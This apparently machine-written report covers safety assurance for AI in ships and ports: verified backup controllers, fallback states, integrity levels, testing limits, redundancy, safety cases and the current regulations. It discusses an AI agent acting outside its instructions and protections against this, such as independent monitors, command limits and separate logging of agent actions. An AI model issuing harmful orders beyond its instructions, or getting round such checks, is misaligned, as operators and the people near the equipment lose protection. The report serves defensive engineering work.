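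Switching controllers can itself be disruptive. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes filters that intervene gradually. Such a filter changes the main controller's command only as much as safety requires, for example by reducing the rudder angle from 10 degrees to 7. But the filter needs an accurate model of how the ship responds, and engineers have to verify that model too.

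Engineers may not need to verify the backup in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues proved in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) that checks during operation can replace that verification. Before accepting a command, the monitor confirms that the backup has a safe plan for what follows. If it has none, the system continues with the last plan that passed. In one of their case studies, neural networks kept groups of F-16 aircraft from colliding, even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

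These proofs depend on assumptions about how the vehicle moves and what its sensors detect. If the monitor doesn't detect the barge, it won't switch to the simple controller. Sha adds that the complex software must not be able to corrupt the simple controller or keep it from running on time, so running both on one ordinary computer could remove the protection. A backup controller also doesn't help if the equipment it commands isn't working. Even a perfect one on the Dali would have lost the use of the rudder and engine in the blackout.

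### When a ship cannot simply stop

Unlike a driverless vehicle in a container yard, a ship without propulsion drifts with the wind and current. In the channel at Baltimore, the Dali had about 80 metres of water between its hull and the bank on either side. A current of 1 knot across the channel would carry a stopped ship that far in just over two and a half minutes.

Wind pushes on the side of a ship with a force of roughly

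F = ½·ρ·C·A·w²

where ρ is the density of air, C is a factor for the ship's shape, A is the area facing the wind and w is the wind speed. If a loaded container ship has 10,000 square metres of side, C is 1 and the wind blows at 15 metres a second, the force is about 138 tonnes. Two strong tugs might just hold the ship. Even then, it would block the channel for the ships behind it, which need a long distance to stop themselves.

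Designers therefore plan different fallback states for different parts of the voyage. The MASS Code defines a fallback state as one that designers choose in advance for when the ship can't stay within the conditions it was approved for. A ship that is outside those conditions and has not reached a fallback state is in what the code calls an unsafe state. The plan for each fallback state has to cover how the ship enters it, stays there safely and eventually recovers.

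Other organisations use similar ideas under different names. EMSA, the European Maritime Safety Agency, calls the condition a "Minimum Risk Condition" and describes it as a "safe(r) state", a sensible wording because it doesn't imply complete safety. JSTRA's *Risk analysis procedure for autonomous ships*, a Japanese manual, uses "fallback" for the measures that reduce risk after a malfunction, a cyberattack or a departure from the conditions the system was designed for.

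The table gives plausible choices, based mainly on how ships work and on ordinary seamanship.

| Situation | Possible fallback state | What must still work | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open ocean | Drift, or hold a slow course into the waves | Nothing to drift; engine and rudder to hold a course | Other ships, or land if repairs take days |
| Coastal water | Anchor | Anchor gear, in water shallow enough | The anchor drags or damages a cable |
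| Narrow channel | Continue slowly to a wider place, or let tugs hold the ship | Engine, rudder and position, or tugs close by | The failure has disabled one of these |
| Approach to a berth | Return to a waiting area | Engine, rudder and room to turn | Traffic behind the ship |
| Lost link to shore | Follow a stored route to a safe place | Navigation equipment on board | Nobody ashore can correct an error |

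Each fallback state depends on equipment that may also have failed. A ship cannot reliably hold its position by satellite when the signals are being spoofed, and it cannot steer to a wider place if it has lost all electrical power. The MASS Code therefore allows several fallback states and calls for independent layers of protection in proportion to the risk. Under the code, designers should also consider events that affect several systems at once.

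The ship has to detect when to enter the fallback state. Under the code, an autonomous system should be able to detect whether it is operating within the conditions it was designed for. iTrust, SUTD (2023), a research centre in Singapore, warns that remotely controlled ships with nobody aboard cannot assess whether they can handle a situation or hand back control when the automation falters, so they depend on operators ashore to notice. If this is right, designers would need to add a separate monitor, because people are poor at spotting failures that trigger no alarm.

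### Which measure stops which failure

Most of the measures protect against some of the three kinds of loss of control but do little about the others. The entries below are judgements based on how each measure works.

| Measure | The controller fails | An intruder takes it over | An AI acts outside its instructions | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent safety function | Strong, if its action is safe | Strong, if the intruder can't reach it | Strong, for the dangers it covers | Extra equipment and false trips |
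| Limits on commands | Blocks extreme orders only | Same, if the intruder can't change the limits | Same, if the AI can't change them | May block an emergency action |
| Separated networks | Little help, except against spreading faults | Slows or stops movement to the machinery | Restricts what the AI can reach | Slower work and more upkeep |
| Outward-only data flow | Little help | Blocks commands through that link | Leaves the AI able only to advise | People must enter the results |
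| Simple verified backup | Strong, if sensors and machinery work | Helps only if it is isolated | Strong against physical danger | Verification and lost performance |
| Fallback state | Limits the harm | Limits the harm, if the intruder can't block it | Limits the harm, if the AI can't block it | Delay, tugs and spare equipment |

A port would need a different combination of safeguards from a ship. If ransomware destroyed the yard record, the port could restore it from a recent backup on a separate network, but a crane's safety functions would not help. A fixed rule that rejects any berth beside hazardous cargo would block such an assignment whether it came from a faulty planner, an intruder or a disobedient AI agent. But neither the backup nor the rule would prevent a berth planner from sending too many ships to one port, because each assignment could be within the rules.

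### What nine agencies recommend for AI

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which also places AI on the Purdue model, applies much of this thinking to AI. The US and Australian cyber security agencies and seven partners published the voluntary guidance in December 2025. Its four principles are that operators should understand AI's particular risks, use it in OT only where there is a good case for it, set clear responsibilities and test the AI, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely.

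The agencies advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", mainly because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions on its own and can invent plausible but false information. They also warn that AI may respond too slowly for industrial equipment. AI decisions are also hard to explain, and the agencies consider it an open question whether the tools for explaining them are good enough for operational technology.

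Before buying an AI system, operators should ask whether established technology would do the job. If they go ahead, the agencies recommend several measures:

- Send data out of the OT network to the AI without giving it lasting access back in.
- Limit AI's active control of equipment when no person is involved in the decision.
- Set thresholds at which the system goes back to conventional automation or manual work.
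- Test the AI away from live equipment first.
- Log its actions under an identity separate from those of staff and other machines.

The last item would help if an agent sent valid orders through the normal channel, because investigators could at least tell which orders came from the agent. The agencies also want suppliers to disclose any AI in their products and let the operator switch it off. Without that disclosure, a port might not know that its crane software contains a learned model, and so could not plan for the model's failure.

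The guidance leaves operators to set the thresholds, which is hard. It tells them to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose a monitor checks an AI controller every minute and wrongly orders a switch once in 10,000 checks, or about 53 times a year. If the controller has one real fault a year, only about 1 switch in 54 is necessary, and staff may start ignoring the monitor or turn it off. A less sensitive monitor would order fewer unnecessary switches but might miss the real fault.

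The advice on language models is also less clear than it sounds, because the guidance does not define a safety decision. Choosing when to shut down an engine is clearly one. Choosing a berth is harder to classify, because this otherwise routine planning can affect safety when the adjacent berth holds hazardous cargo. The fully worked examples in the guidance cover predicting maintenance, where a person can review the forecast before anything moves, so they offer little help with a berth planner that sends orders straight to machines. A port could treat a decision as a safety decision if a wrong answer might injure somebody before a person or a separate system checked it. By that test, a berth plan sent directly to machines would be a safety decision, but the same plan would be an ordinary recommendation if a planner properly reviewed it first.

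## Can an AI controller be shown to be safe enough?

Even if an AI controller has a safety function and a simple backup, someone has to decide whether the whole system is safe enough to use. For conventional equipment, engineers set a limit on how often it may fail dangerously, then use analysis and testing to show that it stays within that limit. This is much harder with AI because testing cannot demonstrate very low failure rates in a reasonable time, and a second copy of an AI model tends to make the same mistakes as the first.

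### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, is the general standard for electronic safety systems, and many industries base their own standards on it. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), and SIL 4 is the most demanding. The limits below come from Lundteigen's *Functional Safety* (2026).

| Level | Chance of failing when needed (needed less than once a year) | Dangerous failures per hour (needed more often, or continuously) |
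|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

The middle column applies to a trip that stops a ship's engine when the oil pressure falls, because it may not have to act for years. A controller that steers the ship all day falls under the right-hand column. Analysts choose the level by comparing the risk without protection with the risk that the owner or regulator will accept. A higher level also means stricter rules for design, programming and review, because calculated failure rates don't account for many design mistakes.

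Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that an AI assistance system normally needs no safety integrity level if a person can always override it. At sea, that condition can be hard to meet in practice, as the grounding of the *Royal Majesty* showed.

### AI in the standard

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 is still current. Its table of software techniques rates AI for fault correction "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above. At SIL 1 the rating is "neither recommended nor not recommended", according to *AI at work* (2021).

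Experts disagree about how much this entry covers. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) applies it to AI in general, and Lundteigen writes that the edition does not permit AI, which is stronger than the table's wording. Braband and Schäbe think the entry is about software that corrects faults in a running control system, so it would not cover an AI controller. Their reading fits the wording better, but it doesn't help a designer much, because safety software must also be predictable, testable and simple enough to understand, and it must meet its specification. Lundteigen points out that an AI system's specification is only implicit in its training data, and that nobody can review the trained system as they would ordinary code.

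Engineers once had similar doubts about all software. Before the 1980s they built safety systems from electromechanical relays, and many objected to programmable controllers because faults in a program could stay hidden for years. They later developed methods for writing and checking such programs, and the first edition of IEC 61508 followed in 1998. AI may gain acceptance in the same way, though engineers can't read an AI model as they could a conventional program.

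The gap in reliability is also large. AI models typically aim for 80 to 99 per cent accuracy, according to *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which is about railways. An example shows how accuracy relates to an hourly failure rate. If a camera system checks for obstacles once a second and is right 99 per cent of the time, it makes 36 errors an hour. To keep dangerous failures below one in ten million hours, fewer than one in 360 million of those errors could be dangerous. Most errors are probably harmless, because the next picture corrects them, but it would be very hard to show that so few are dangerous.

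### How long a test would take

Suppose an AI controller runs for T hours without a dangerous failure. If its true failure rate is a constant λ per hour, the chance of seeing no failures is e^(−λT), which falls to 5 per cent when λT is about 3. The test therefore shows, with 95 per cent confidence, that

λ < 3 / T

To support a claim that the controller fails less than once per ten million hours, the upper limit for SIL 3, a test would have to run for 30 million hours without a failure. That would take one ship about 3,400 years. If the controller failed once during the test, the required time would rise to about 47 million hours.

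If 500 ships, about the number of orders for HiNAS Control, shared the testing and ran the same controller day and night, they would need about seven years. But the result would hold only for the conditions and software version tested. If the supplier updated the model after three years, the count would, strictly speaking, have to start again. Seven years of testing in open water would also provide little evidence of how the controller handles a crowded harbour in fog.

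Braband and Schäbe put the requirement for SIL 4 at 300 million failure-free hours and note that such totals are hard to accumulate in practice. Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, argued more generally in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability that life-critical software needs, even if several versions of the software check one another.

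Simulation is much faster. A hundred computers, each running 1,000 times faster than real time, could simulate 3,400 years in under two weeks. But they would test the controller only in situations the simulator can produce, and a real ship may meet one that the simulator's builders did not think of.

Testing works better for more modest claims. For a safety function that acts only when needed, the same rule applies to the number of times it is called on to act. If it works 300 times out of 300, its chance of failing each time is probably below 1 in 100, the upper limit for SIL 2. Reaching the SIL 3 limit of 1 in 1,000 with the same confidence takes 3,000 successes without a failure. Engineers can stage that many tests, although the test conditions have to be realistic.

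Another possible target is the safety of conventional ships. DNV, a company that certifies ships, wants autonomous ships to be at least as safe, according to Neurohr and colleagues. If conventional ships of some type had one serious accident per 100 ship-years (an invented figure), 300 ship-years without one would support the claim that autonomous ships meet this target, but ten ships would still take 30 years to accumulate them.

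### Why a second copy helps so little

If one device isn't reliable enough, designers can install two and let either do the job. Lundteigen, in *Reliability Analysis*, explains how to calculate the benefit. Suppose a protective device develops dangerous hidden faults at a rate λ of one in a million hours, and technicians test it and repair any fault every τ = 8,760 hours, or once a year. Just after a test the device works, and just before the next one the chance of a hidden fault is about λτ. On average, its chance of failing when needed is

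λτ / 2 = 0.0044

For two devices that fail independently, the average chance that both have failed is (λτ)²/3, or 0.000026. This is about 170 times better, but some faults disable both devices. The beta-factor model assumes that a share β of each device's faults also affects the other:

P = β·λτ/2 + [(1 − β)·λτ]²/3

| Share of faults in common (β) | Chance that both fail when needed | Matching level |
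|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000026 | SIL 4 |
| 10 per cent | 0.00046 | SIL 3 |
| 50 per cent | 0.0022 | SIL 2 |
| 100 per cent | 0.0044, the same as one device | SIL 2 |

If the two devices share 10 per cent of their failures, the pair fails about 18 times as often as an independent pair would. Lundteigen gives 1 to 10 per cent as the typical range for safety equipment. Because shared failures are rare, engineers often estimate β with a checklist that awards points for precautions such as separate cables and different physical principles. Houston's container terminals lost their main storage and its backup on the same morning, and would presumably have received a low score on such a checklist.

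Two copies of one AI model share far more than 10 per cent of their faults. They may have separate processors and power supplies, but they were trained on the same data and normally give the same answer to the same picture. For mistakes in what the model learned, β is close to 100 per cent, so the second copy adds almost no protection against them.

The formula is only a rough guide here because it assumes that faults appear at random and that the yearly test finds them. A model's blind spot is there from the first day, and a test won't find it unless it includes that case.

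Two different models should share fewer mistakes, although language models from different companies often choose the same wrong answer. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, studied driverless freight trains and concluded that a single machine-learning detector could not reach SIL 3. They proposed two independent detectors, so that the train treats the track as blocked if either one reports an obstacle. They suggest that the detectors could be two differently trained neural networks, but someone would have to show that the networks fail independently. The design also doubles the sources of false alarms. A freight train can usually stop safely for a false alarm, but a ship in a narrow channel may not be able to.

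### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Long before modern AI, some engineers hoped to make software reliable by having separate teams write the same program and using the majority result. This approach, called N-version programming, depends on the programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Leveson later developed the hazard analysis method STPA.

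Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked from the same specification and were not allowed to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all of them on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

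Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99 per cent of the time. But in 1,255 cases, two or more programs failed together. Given their individual failure rates, about 126 such cases would have been expected if the programs had failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Some students, including some at different universities, had made the same subtle mistakes. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in theory but not after a computer has rounded the numbers. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer contained several mistakes that others had also made.

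Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not apply to other programs. Theirs were short, at most about 1,000 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the work. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accusing some of these critics of misrepresenting their work.

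The experiment's results suggest that separate versions still help. On average, one program failed on about 700 of the million cases. The published counts imply that a majority vote among three randomly chosen programs would have failed on about 37, if a vote fails whenever two of the three programs do. That is about 19 times fewer failures than one program, but if the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on only about one case. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that a later partial replication by Hatton also found that versions did not fail independently, but that he argued they could still be worth having.

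Developers can now ask several language models to write the versions, which is much cheaper than hiring several teams. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) points out that most research on such code measures whether it works or how varied it looks, neither of which shows whether two versions will fail on the same input.

### Safety cases

Since testing and redundancy are not enough, developers may have to combine several kinds of evidence. They can do this in a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Molloy recommends safety cases as a way to comply with goal-based rules such as the MASS Code, which set out what a ship must achieve and leave the method to the designer. He also reports that many people in shipping are unfamiliar with such rules, and that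 this has delayed approvals even for trials.

The University of York's method for machine learning, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), has six stages. The invented example below applies them to camera software that looks for barges ahead of a ship in a channel.

1. Developers work out what the ship needs from the software. If the ship takes 2,154 metres to switch controllers and stop, the software has to find a barge before it is that close.
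2. They turn this into a measurable requirement, such as finding 99.9 per cent of barges at 2,500 metres by day, at night and in rain.
3. They show that the training and test pictures cover those conditions, including unlit barges.
4. They justify their choice of model and how they trained it.
5. They test the model on pictures that played no part in its development.
6. They check that it still works on the ship, with a vibrating camera and salt on the lens, and monitor it in service.

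At each stage, the developers also write down why the evidence is good enough, which makes weak points easier to find. For example, an assessor can ask how many of the night pictures show barges without lights. But a safety case can be well organised and still leave out a hazard, and its writers usually want the system approved, so how useful it is depends largely on whether the assessor is independent and looks for gaps.

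Braband and Schäbe propose more numerical evidence. They treat an AI's mistakes as random failures and give them part of the system's permitted failure rate. Suppose the camera software scores each picture and reports a barge if the score is above a threshold. Scores average 0 for pictures of empty water and 6 for pictures of barges, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. With the threshold at 3, the software misses 0.13 per cent of barges and raises a false alarm on the same share of empty pictures. Lowering the threshold to 1 cuts the misses to about three barges in ten million, but increases false alarms to 16 per cent of empty pictures.

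The very low miss rate depends on the bell curve being right for the rarest scores, where there is little data to check it. An unlit barge in fog might not fit the curve. Braband and Schäbe call their own version of this example academic because it assumes the true distribution is known.

International standards give developers limited help so far. ISO/IEC's 2024 technical report *Artificial intelligence* (TR 5469) covers ways to supervise an AI system, restrict it and switch away from it. But Ladkin (2024) explains in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that the report contains guidance but no requirements. He also argues that it mainly describes AI that makes predictions, a description that does not fit AI that controls a machine directly, such as the neural network that helped fly an experimental NASA F-15. If he is right, the guidance suits the barge detector better than an AI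 autopilot.

Lundteigen reports that work has begun on turning the technical report into a formal standard. According to *Railway Applications*, a planned amendment to the European standard for railway software will include guidance on using AI where safety does not depend on it. IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) concludes that conventional good practice does not cover AI and that developers will need other safety arguments. It also concludes that nobody has yet agreed on what good practice for AI would be.

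### Tests against the rules of the road

An AI system that steers a ship has to obey the international collision regulations (COLREGs). When two power-driven ships are crossing, the one that has the other on its right must keep out of the way, and the second ship normally holds its course and speed. Ships that meet head-on both turn right. Developers usually test their software in simulated encounters first.

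The basic measurement is how close the ships will come. If r is the other ship's position relative to one's own, and w is its relative velocity, then the time until they are closest and the distance at that moment are

t = −(r·w) / |w|²

d = |r + w·t|

Suppose an AI-steered ship is heading north at 10 knots, and another ship 4 nautical miles to the north and 4 to the east is heading west at the same speed. The formula gives a distance of zero in 24 minutes, which means a collision. The other ship is on the AI ship's right, so the AI must give way. If it immediately turns 30 degrees to the right, the ships will pass about 1.5 nautical miles apart, with the AI's ship going behind the other.

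A test has to check more than how far apart the ships pass. The rules require a turn to be large enough for the other ship to notice. Software that makes fifteen turns of 2 degrees might pass at a safe distance but leave the other ship's officer unsure what it is doing. The rules also call for good seamanship and action in "ample time", but they give no numbers. Testers have to choose their own, so two laboratories could give the same software different marks.

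The problem is harder when several ships meet, because most of the steering rules describe two ships at a time. A ship may have to hold its course for one neighbour while giving way to another. There are also too many combinations to test. If a tester allows each other ship 12 bearings, 12 headings and 5 speeds, there are 720 possible encounters with one ship and about 373 million with three, before considering weather or distance.

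Testers therefore use samples of encounters. One common set, the Imazu problems, has 22 encounters with up to three other ships. It is useful for comparing programs, but its designer chose the encounters for variety, so the results do not show how often a program will fail at sea. Even if the encounters were a random sample, passing all 22 would only be evidence that the program fails in fewer than about 13 per cent of encounters.

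A simulator may also leave out the radio calls and sound signals that most autonomous navigation systems can't yet interpret, or assume that the other ships obey the rules. Software can pass every test and still cause an accident at sea without malfunctioning. ISO 21448, a standard for cars that Neurohr and colleagues consider relevant to other vehicles, covers this kind of risk.

### Certifying only the backup

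Much of this difficulty goes away if engineers don't have to prove that the AI is highly reliable. In the Simplex architecture, a simple verified controller can take over from the AI, so engineers can focus on proving that this controller and the monitor that switches to it are reliable. IEC 61508 allows a similar arrangement, in which separate safety functions protect against errors by the ordinary control system.

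Adding a backup that stops dangerous orders greatly reduces the testing needed. Suppose the AI gives a dangerous order no more than once in 10,000 hours, and the backup misses no more than 1 in 1,000 of those orders. If the two fail independently, a dangerous order gets through at most once in ten million hours. To support the figure for the AI, engineers need 30,000 hours of operation without a dangerous order, or about four months on ten ships. To support the figure for the backup, they need 3,000 tests in which it stops a dangerous order every time, and they can stage these tests. They can also check the backup's short program line by line.

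However, the backup may need the same sensors as the AI, so a false satellite position, for example, could cause both to fail. If such shared problems caused even 1 per cent of the AI's dangerous orders, dangerous orders would get through about 11 times as often as calculated.

Testing can't easily rule out these shared causes. To show that they account for fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the AI's dangerous orders, engineers would have to see the backup stop 3,000 real ones. If the AI gives one dangerous order every 10,000 hours, this would take 30 million hours, as long as testing the AI alone to the same standard. Staging dangerous orders doesn't solve the problem, because engineers can only stage the shared causes they already know about.

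Designers therefore have to make the backup independent by giving it different sensors. This is practical for fixed dangers such as channel banks and bridges, which a separate radar and depth sounder can detect without any AI. A small wooden boat among waves is harder to detect and may require a learned model. A backup that contains one is no longer simple, and its designers would have to prove that the model is reliable. The berth rule that keeps ships away from hazardous cargo needs no sensors, but if it uses the same cargo records as the AI planner, one missing entry can cause both to fail.

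## What do the rules require?

Few binding rules deal with AI in shipping. The international code for autonomous ships is voluntary, the binding cybersecurity rules are mostly about keeping intruders out, and the European Union's AI Act leaves ports and ships off its list of critical infrastructure.

A ship's main regulator is its flag state, the country that registers it. The flag state certifies that the ship meets the requirements of IMO treaties. It often leaves the inspections to a classification society, a body such as DNV that also writes technical rules for ships. A port must follow the law of the country it is in.

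| Rule | Who is bound | Since when | Who checks | Does it cover AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASS Code | Nobody; flag states may apply it to cargo ships | 1 July 2026 | Flag state or classification society | Yes, as software |
| UR E26 and E27 | Builders and suppliers of new ships | Building contracts from 1 July 2024 | Classification society | Only as one of the ship's computer systems |
| IMO cyber guidelines | Nobody directly | 2017; part of company audits since 2021 | Flag state or classification society | Not specifically |
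| US Coast Guard cyber rule | US-flagged ships, US port facilities | July 2025, in stages to July 2027 | Coast Guard | Not specifically |
| VDES rules | Nobody; ships may carry it instead of AIS | From 1 January 2028 | Flag state or classification society | No |
| NIS2 directive | Larger port and shipping companies in the EU | October 2024, through national laws | National authorities | Not specifically |
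| AI Act, high-risk duties | Makers and users of AI in listed infrastructure | From 2 December 2027 | The makers, then national authorities | Yes, but the list omits shipping |
| NIST profile | Nobody | In preparation | Nobody | Yes |

### The code for autonomous ships

The IMO adopted the MASS Code in May 2026. The code supplements existing treaties and is meant to make autonomous and remotely controlled ships as safe as conventional ones. It covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026). Gross tonnage measures a ship's internal volume, and a ship of 500 gross tonnage is a small coastal cargo ship.

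The code has the same scope as the general part of SOLAS, which applies to international voyages. The best-known autonomous ships in service, such as the Zhi Fei and the four in Japan, sail domestic routes, and one of the Japanese ships is a passenger ferry. The code therefore probably covers none of them unless their governments choose to apply it.

An owner who wants approval starts by describing what the ship will do, where it will sail, which functions software will control and who will supervise them. The owner then assesses the risks and agrees a test plan with the flag state. If the ship passes, it gets a certificate that depends on yearly surveys. A remote operations centre needs a separate certificate for each ship it operates. A software update that may affect the system's stability can require another survey, which should catch some of the problems that arise when a supplier replaces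 a model.

The code that IMO adopted makes one human master responsible for the ship at any given time. The master may be ashore only if nobody is aboard. The override should be simple to use, take effect immediately and be independent of the system it overrides. The people who may have to take over should have "ample time" to understand the situation, but the code sets no number of minutes. Some of the ships' masters whom Wróbel and colleagues surveyed needed up to 10 minutes in an emergency, so a flag state would have to judge whether people taking over a ship in a narrow channel would have that long.

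Friedman's legal analysis of a late draft, *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2026), sees a contradiction between autonomy and the human oversight the code requires. The code calls a function autonomous if software can decide on control actions by itself under specified conditions. A person can supervise such a function without making each decision, so the contradiction is smaller than it seems. But making the master responsible does not ensure that the master will notice a silent failure. Friedman also objects that the code addresses cyber risks to the ship but neglects the harm the ship's systems could do to others, such as interfering with a coastal state's communications.

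The code sets principles for software in general and does not single out AI, although IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026) describes the ships as "AI-enabled". Under these principles, software should have clearly defined operating conditions, and its decisions should be explainable. Each flag state will have to decide what counts as an explanation of a neural network's decision, and different states may set different standards.

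AI assistants on crewed ships are a borderline case. The code's preamble excludes ships that merely have better automation. But its definition of a control action includes gathering and analysing information, so software that identifies other vessels by itself might count as autonomous. The flag state decides, because the code applies only where the flag state finds the existing rules impracticable or insufficient.

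The IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version of the code by 1 July 2030, to take effect on 1 January 2032. Before then, it wants to collect experience with the voluntary code. Its safety committee is due to agree how to do this at its next meeting, on 14 to 18 December 2026 (IMO, *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee*, 2026). DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026) describes 2032 as the earliest date and reports that the committee may have to reconsider it. Governments can adopt the mandatory code before the IMO has finished collecting experience.

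### Cyber security on ships and in American ports

The most detailed cyber rules for ships come from the International Association of Classification Societies, whose twelve members class most of the world's merchant tonnage. Its unified requirement (UR) E26 covers the ship as a whole, and UR E27 covers individual systems. These requirements are not law, but in practice most builders have to comply because a ship without a recognised class is hard to insure and employ.

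Under E26, the builder lists the ship's computer systems, divides its networks into zones and controls their connections to the outside. Local backup controls must be independent of the main control system, and a system disabled by an attack must fall back to a minimal-risk condition. E27 requires security features in each product, such as user identification and protection against malicious code. Surveyors check the design, watch tests before delivery and inspect the ship in service.

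These rules address the poorly separated ship networks that Rob Lee of Dragos described. They also help keep intruders out of an AI navigation system, but surveyors do not use them to judge whether the system steers well.

For older ships, the main international standard is the IMO's cyber guidelines, which are only recommendations. They have some force through the International Safety Management (ISM) Code, which requires shipping companies to have a system for managing safety. In 2017 the IMO encouraged flag states to check that this system covers cyber risk, starting with each company's first annual audit after 1 January 2021. An auditor can object if a company ignores the risk, but has little basis for insisting on a particular safeguard.

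The IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026) lists a new revision of these guidelines and separate guidelines on maintaining the software of navigation and communication equipment. The IMO also plans a voluntary Maritime Cyber Code. A working group on the code will meet in 2027, according to DNV.

The US Coast Guard's 2025 rule is binding and more specific. It applies to US-flagged ships, port facilities and offshore installations that already need security plans, and its duties start at different times:

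- Since 16 July 2025, operators have had to report serious cyber incidents.
- By 12 January 2026, they had to train their staff.
- By 16 July 2027, they must appoint a cyber security officer, assess their systems and submit a plan for the Coast Guard's approval.

Operators must also change default passwords, separate their IT and OT networks and hold two cyber drills a year. The rule does not apply to foreign-flagged ships, which carry most of America's overseas trade.

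### VDES and a backup for satellites

From 2028 a ship may carry the VHF Data Exchange System (VDES) instead of AIS. VDES can send more data and adds authentication, which lets a receiver check who sent a message. VDES is optional, so many ships will probably keep sending unauthenticated messages for years, and an attacker could still invent a ship that appears to use AIS.

R-mode, a method of finding a position from radio signals sent from shore, could correct a ship's own false position, which authentication cannot do. Draft standards for R-mode receivers are going to the IMO's December meeting, according to PortNews' *IMO panel moves digital navigation rules closer to approval* (2026).

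### What European law covers

NIS2 is the EU's general directive on cyber security. Member states had to put it into national law by October 2024, though many were late. It covers port authorities, companies that operate equipment in ports, vessel traffic services and shipping companies, generally if they have at least 50 staff or comparable finances. It expressly excludes the individual ships that shipping companies operate.

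These companies must manage the risks to their networks, including risks from suppliers. After a significant incident, they must send a first warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within about a month. National authorities can inspect and fine them. For the most important companies, fines can reach €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

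Under NIS2, an incident can be a fault as well as an attack. A server fault like the one at Charleston could count if it happened at a European port, because it would make a service unavailable. A berth planner that runs normally but sends too many ships to one terminal probably would not count.

The AI Act sets strict duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including safety components used to manage critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The annex does not name ports, shipping, railways or air traffic. An AI system that prevents dangerous pressure in a water main could therefore be high-risk, while one that assigns a ferry to a berth beside hazardous cargo would not be high-risk under this provision.

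From December 2027, the EU will require makers of high-risk AI systems to manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep logs and design for human oversight. It postponed these duties from August 2026. Makers of systems used in infrastructure will assess their own compliance, and national authorities can investigate later.

Two other laws fill part of the gap. The AI Act applies few of its duties directly to marine equipment. Instead, the European Commission has to take the Act's requirements into account when it sets standards for that equipment. Port cranes come under the EU's Machinery Regulation, which from January 2027 requires an outside body to assess certain safety components that use machine learning. Berth-planning software falls outside both provisions because it is neither marine equipment nor part of a crane.

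### The American plan for AI in infrastructure

The United States has no comparable law on AI in infrastructure. In April 2026 its standards agency, NIST, announced planned voluntary guidance to adapt its general AI risk framework to critical infrastructure, including OT. In *Concept Note*, Sheh and Stanley (2026) want the guidance to cover predictable behaviour, explainability and safe failure. The guidance would also help operators tell suppliers what they need from an AI system.

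Their examples include vehicles with simple fail-safe controllers, which resemble the Simplex architecture, and optimisation systems whose performance declines gradually in bad conditions and which alert a supervisor. A berth planner could be one of these optimisation systems. NIST does not appear to have published a draft yet. Until it does, the most specific official advice is the December 2025 guidance from nine cyber security agencies, which is also voluntary.

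### Where the rules run out

None of these rules requires anyone to test whether a port's planning software makes safe decisions. The MASS Code covers ships and their remote operations centres, while NIS2 and the Coast Guard rule protect the port's computers. A regulator might exempt planning software that only gives advice, but a berth planner like Qingdao's does more than that.

The rules also leave a gap for older ships. If ships last 25 years and the fleet stays the same size, owners replace about 4 per cent of it a year. Five years after the first ships built under E26 and E27 enter service, about four-fifths of the fleet would still predate those rules. Meanwhile, suppliers are fitting AI navigation systems to existing ships, which puts new software on networks built to older standards. Better audits could help, and ABS's *Brief* (2026) reports that an IMO sub-committee has begun revising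 the guidelines for applying the ISM Code and is due to finish in 2028.

Shared suppliers are harder to regulate through individual companies. The Coast Guard rule requires operators to arrange for suppliers to report breaches to them. But a port manager cannot easily find out how many neighbouring ports use the same software, and a risk that one port can accept may be too great for a whole coast. Under NIS2, European authorities can assess critical supply chains together, but the directive does not limit how many ports may depend on one supplier. The EU goes further in finance, where supervisors identify critical technology suppliers and oversee them directly. Governments could oversee suppliers of terminal operating systems in the same way.

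AI failures may also go unreported. The Coast Guard rule defines a cyber incident as something that happens "without lawful authority", which may exclude a harmful order that an AI agent sends from its own account. The AI Act requires reports of serious incidents only for high-risk systems, and a disruption of infrastructure counts only if it is both serious and irreversible. A three-day port stoppage might not qualify even if Annex III listed shipping.

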